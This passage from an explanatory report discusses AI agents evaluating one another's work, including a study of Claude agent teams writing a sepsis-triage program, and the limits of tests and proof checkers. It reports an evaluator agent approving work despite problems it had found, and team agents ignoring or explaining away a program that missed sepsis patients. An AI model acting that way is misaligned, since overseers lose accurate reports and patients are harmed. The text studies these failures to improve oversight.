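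The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning. In early runs, it found real problems, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The developer read its logs, looked for verdicts a person would have disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions to address them. Before each stage of the work, the two agents agreed on a written list of what the finished stage had to do. The list for one stage, a level editor for a video game, had 27 points.

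Besides reading the code, the evaluator used a tool that operates a web browser to open the application, click its buttons and inspect what happened. In one comparison, the developer asked for a program for making simple video games. A single agent produced one that looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system cost over 20 times as much and produced games that the developer could play, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

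This is an engineering report, not a controlled trial. The full system also had a third agent that expanded the one-sentence request into a plan with 16 features, and it used far more computing time, so the evaluator may account for only part of the improvement. The developer judged the results knowing which system had produced each, and published no count of false alarms, so the evaluator may have become harsher without becoming more accurate.

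The evaluator's value also depended on the model. The developer began with Claude Opus 4.5, which was working near the limit of its ability, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout. With Opus 4.6, many of the same tasks no longer needed a second agent, so the developer reduced the evaluation to one pass at the end, which still helped with the hardest parts. A team that uses a separate evaluator should try removing it whenever the team changes models, because it may no longer be worth its cost.

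### When nobody checks the whole

Dividing the work can also create errors that a single agent would have caught. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between the goals.

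The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than those written by a single agent. The share caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only about one point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A program could catch every case by treating everyone, so the gap shows that the teams put less weight on safety, not that they were worse at recognising sepsis.

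Judging from the transcripts, this seems to be because agents in teams less often ran the complete program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught about 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. When Srinivasan and colleagues statistically adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. This adjustment doesn't prove the cause, and the same behaviour explained much less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles.

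Adding reviewers did not reliably solve the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything, with and without instructions to consider safety. The most effective setup made one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any file, and had the manager write down the safety requirements first. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models might behave differently.

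The reviewers in these teams had plenty of distance, since each agent had its own context and had not written the module it was reviewing. They still approved parts that worked badly together. A designer who adds an evaluator should also decide who runs the complete product and who has to act on the results.

### Tests and proof checkers

A reviewer who only reads a program has to predict what it will do, while a test runs it. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 read its own programs and predicted that many would pass tests they had failed. Running the tests was enough to correct those verdicts, without changing the conversation, label or model. A test's result doesn't depend on whether the reviewer finds the program's style natural.

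Running a program provides a different kind of evidence from a second opinion. Two models that share a false belief about how a library function works can both approve a program that uses it wrongly, but the program will still fail when it runs. The browser-operating evaluator had the same advantage over one that only read code, because it could press a key and see whether the character moved.

But tests only cover the cases that someone thought of. The model that wrote the invoice program wrongly assumed that every invoice has a date. If it also writes the tests, it will probably make the same assumption and put a date on every test invoice, so the program will pass them all. A different model or person can reduce this risk by writing the tests from the user's request before seeing the program.

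A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof in a formal language and verifies that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. This can establish more than testing, because a formal proof about a sorting program can cover every possible list, while a test might try a thousand. The checker applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasively they explain it.

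However, it checks only what is in the formal statement. Suppose someone wants to prove that a sorting program works, but the statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the checker will correctly accept the proof. The statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Someone has to notice that omission by comparing the statement with what the user wanted, and a reviewer who doesn't share the writer's assumptions could still help with that.

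Many kinds of work have no such check. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with logic and mathematics, where a solution can be much easier to check than to find. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Checking helped least with questions of fact, where a model needs much the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it. For those, the equivalent of running a test is looking the answer up in a reliable source. An essay's argument or a page's design may offer nothing to run or look up, so the verdict still depends on someone's judgement.
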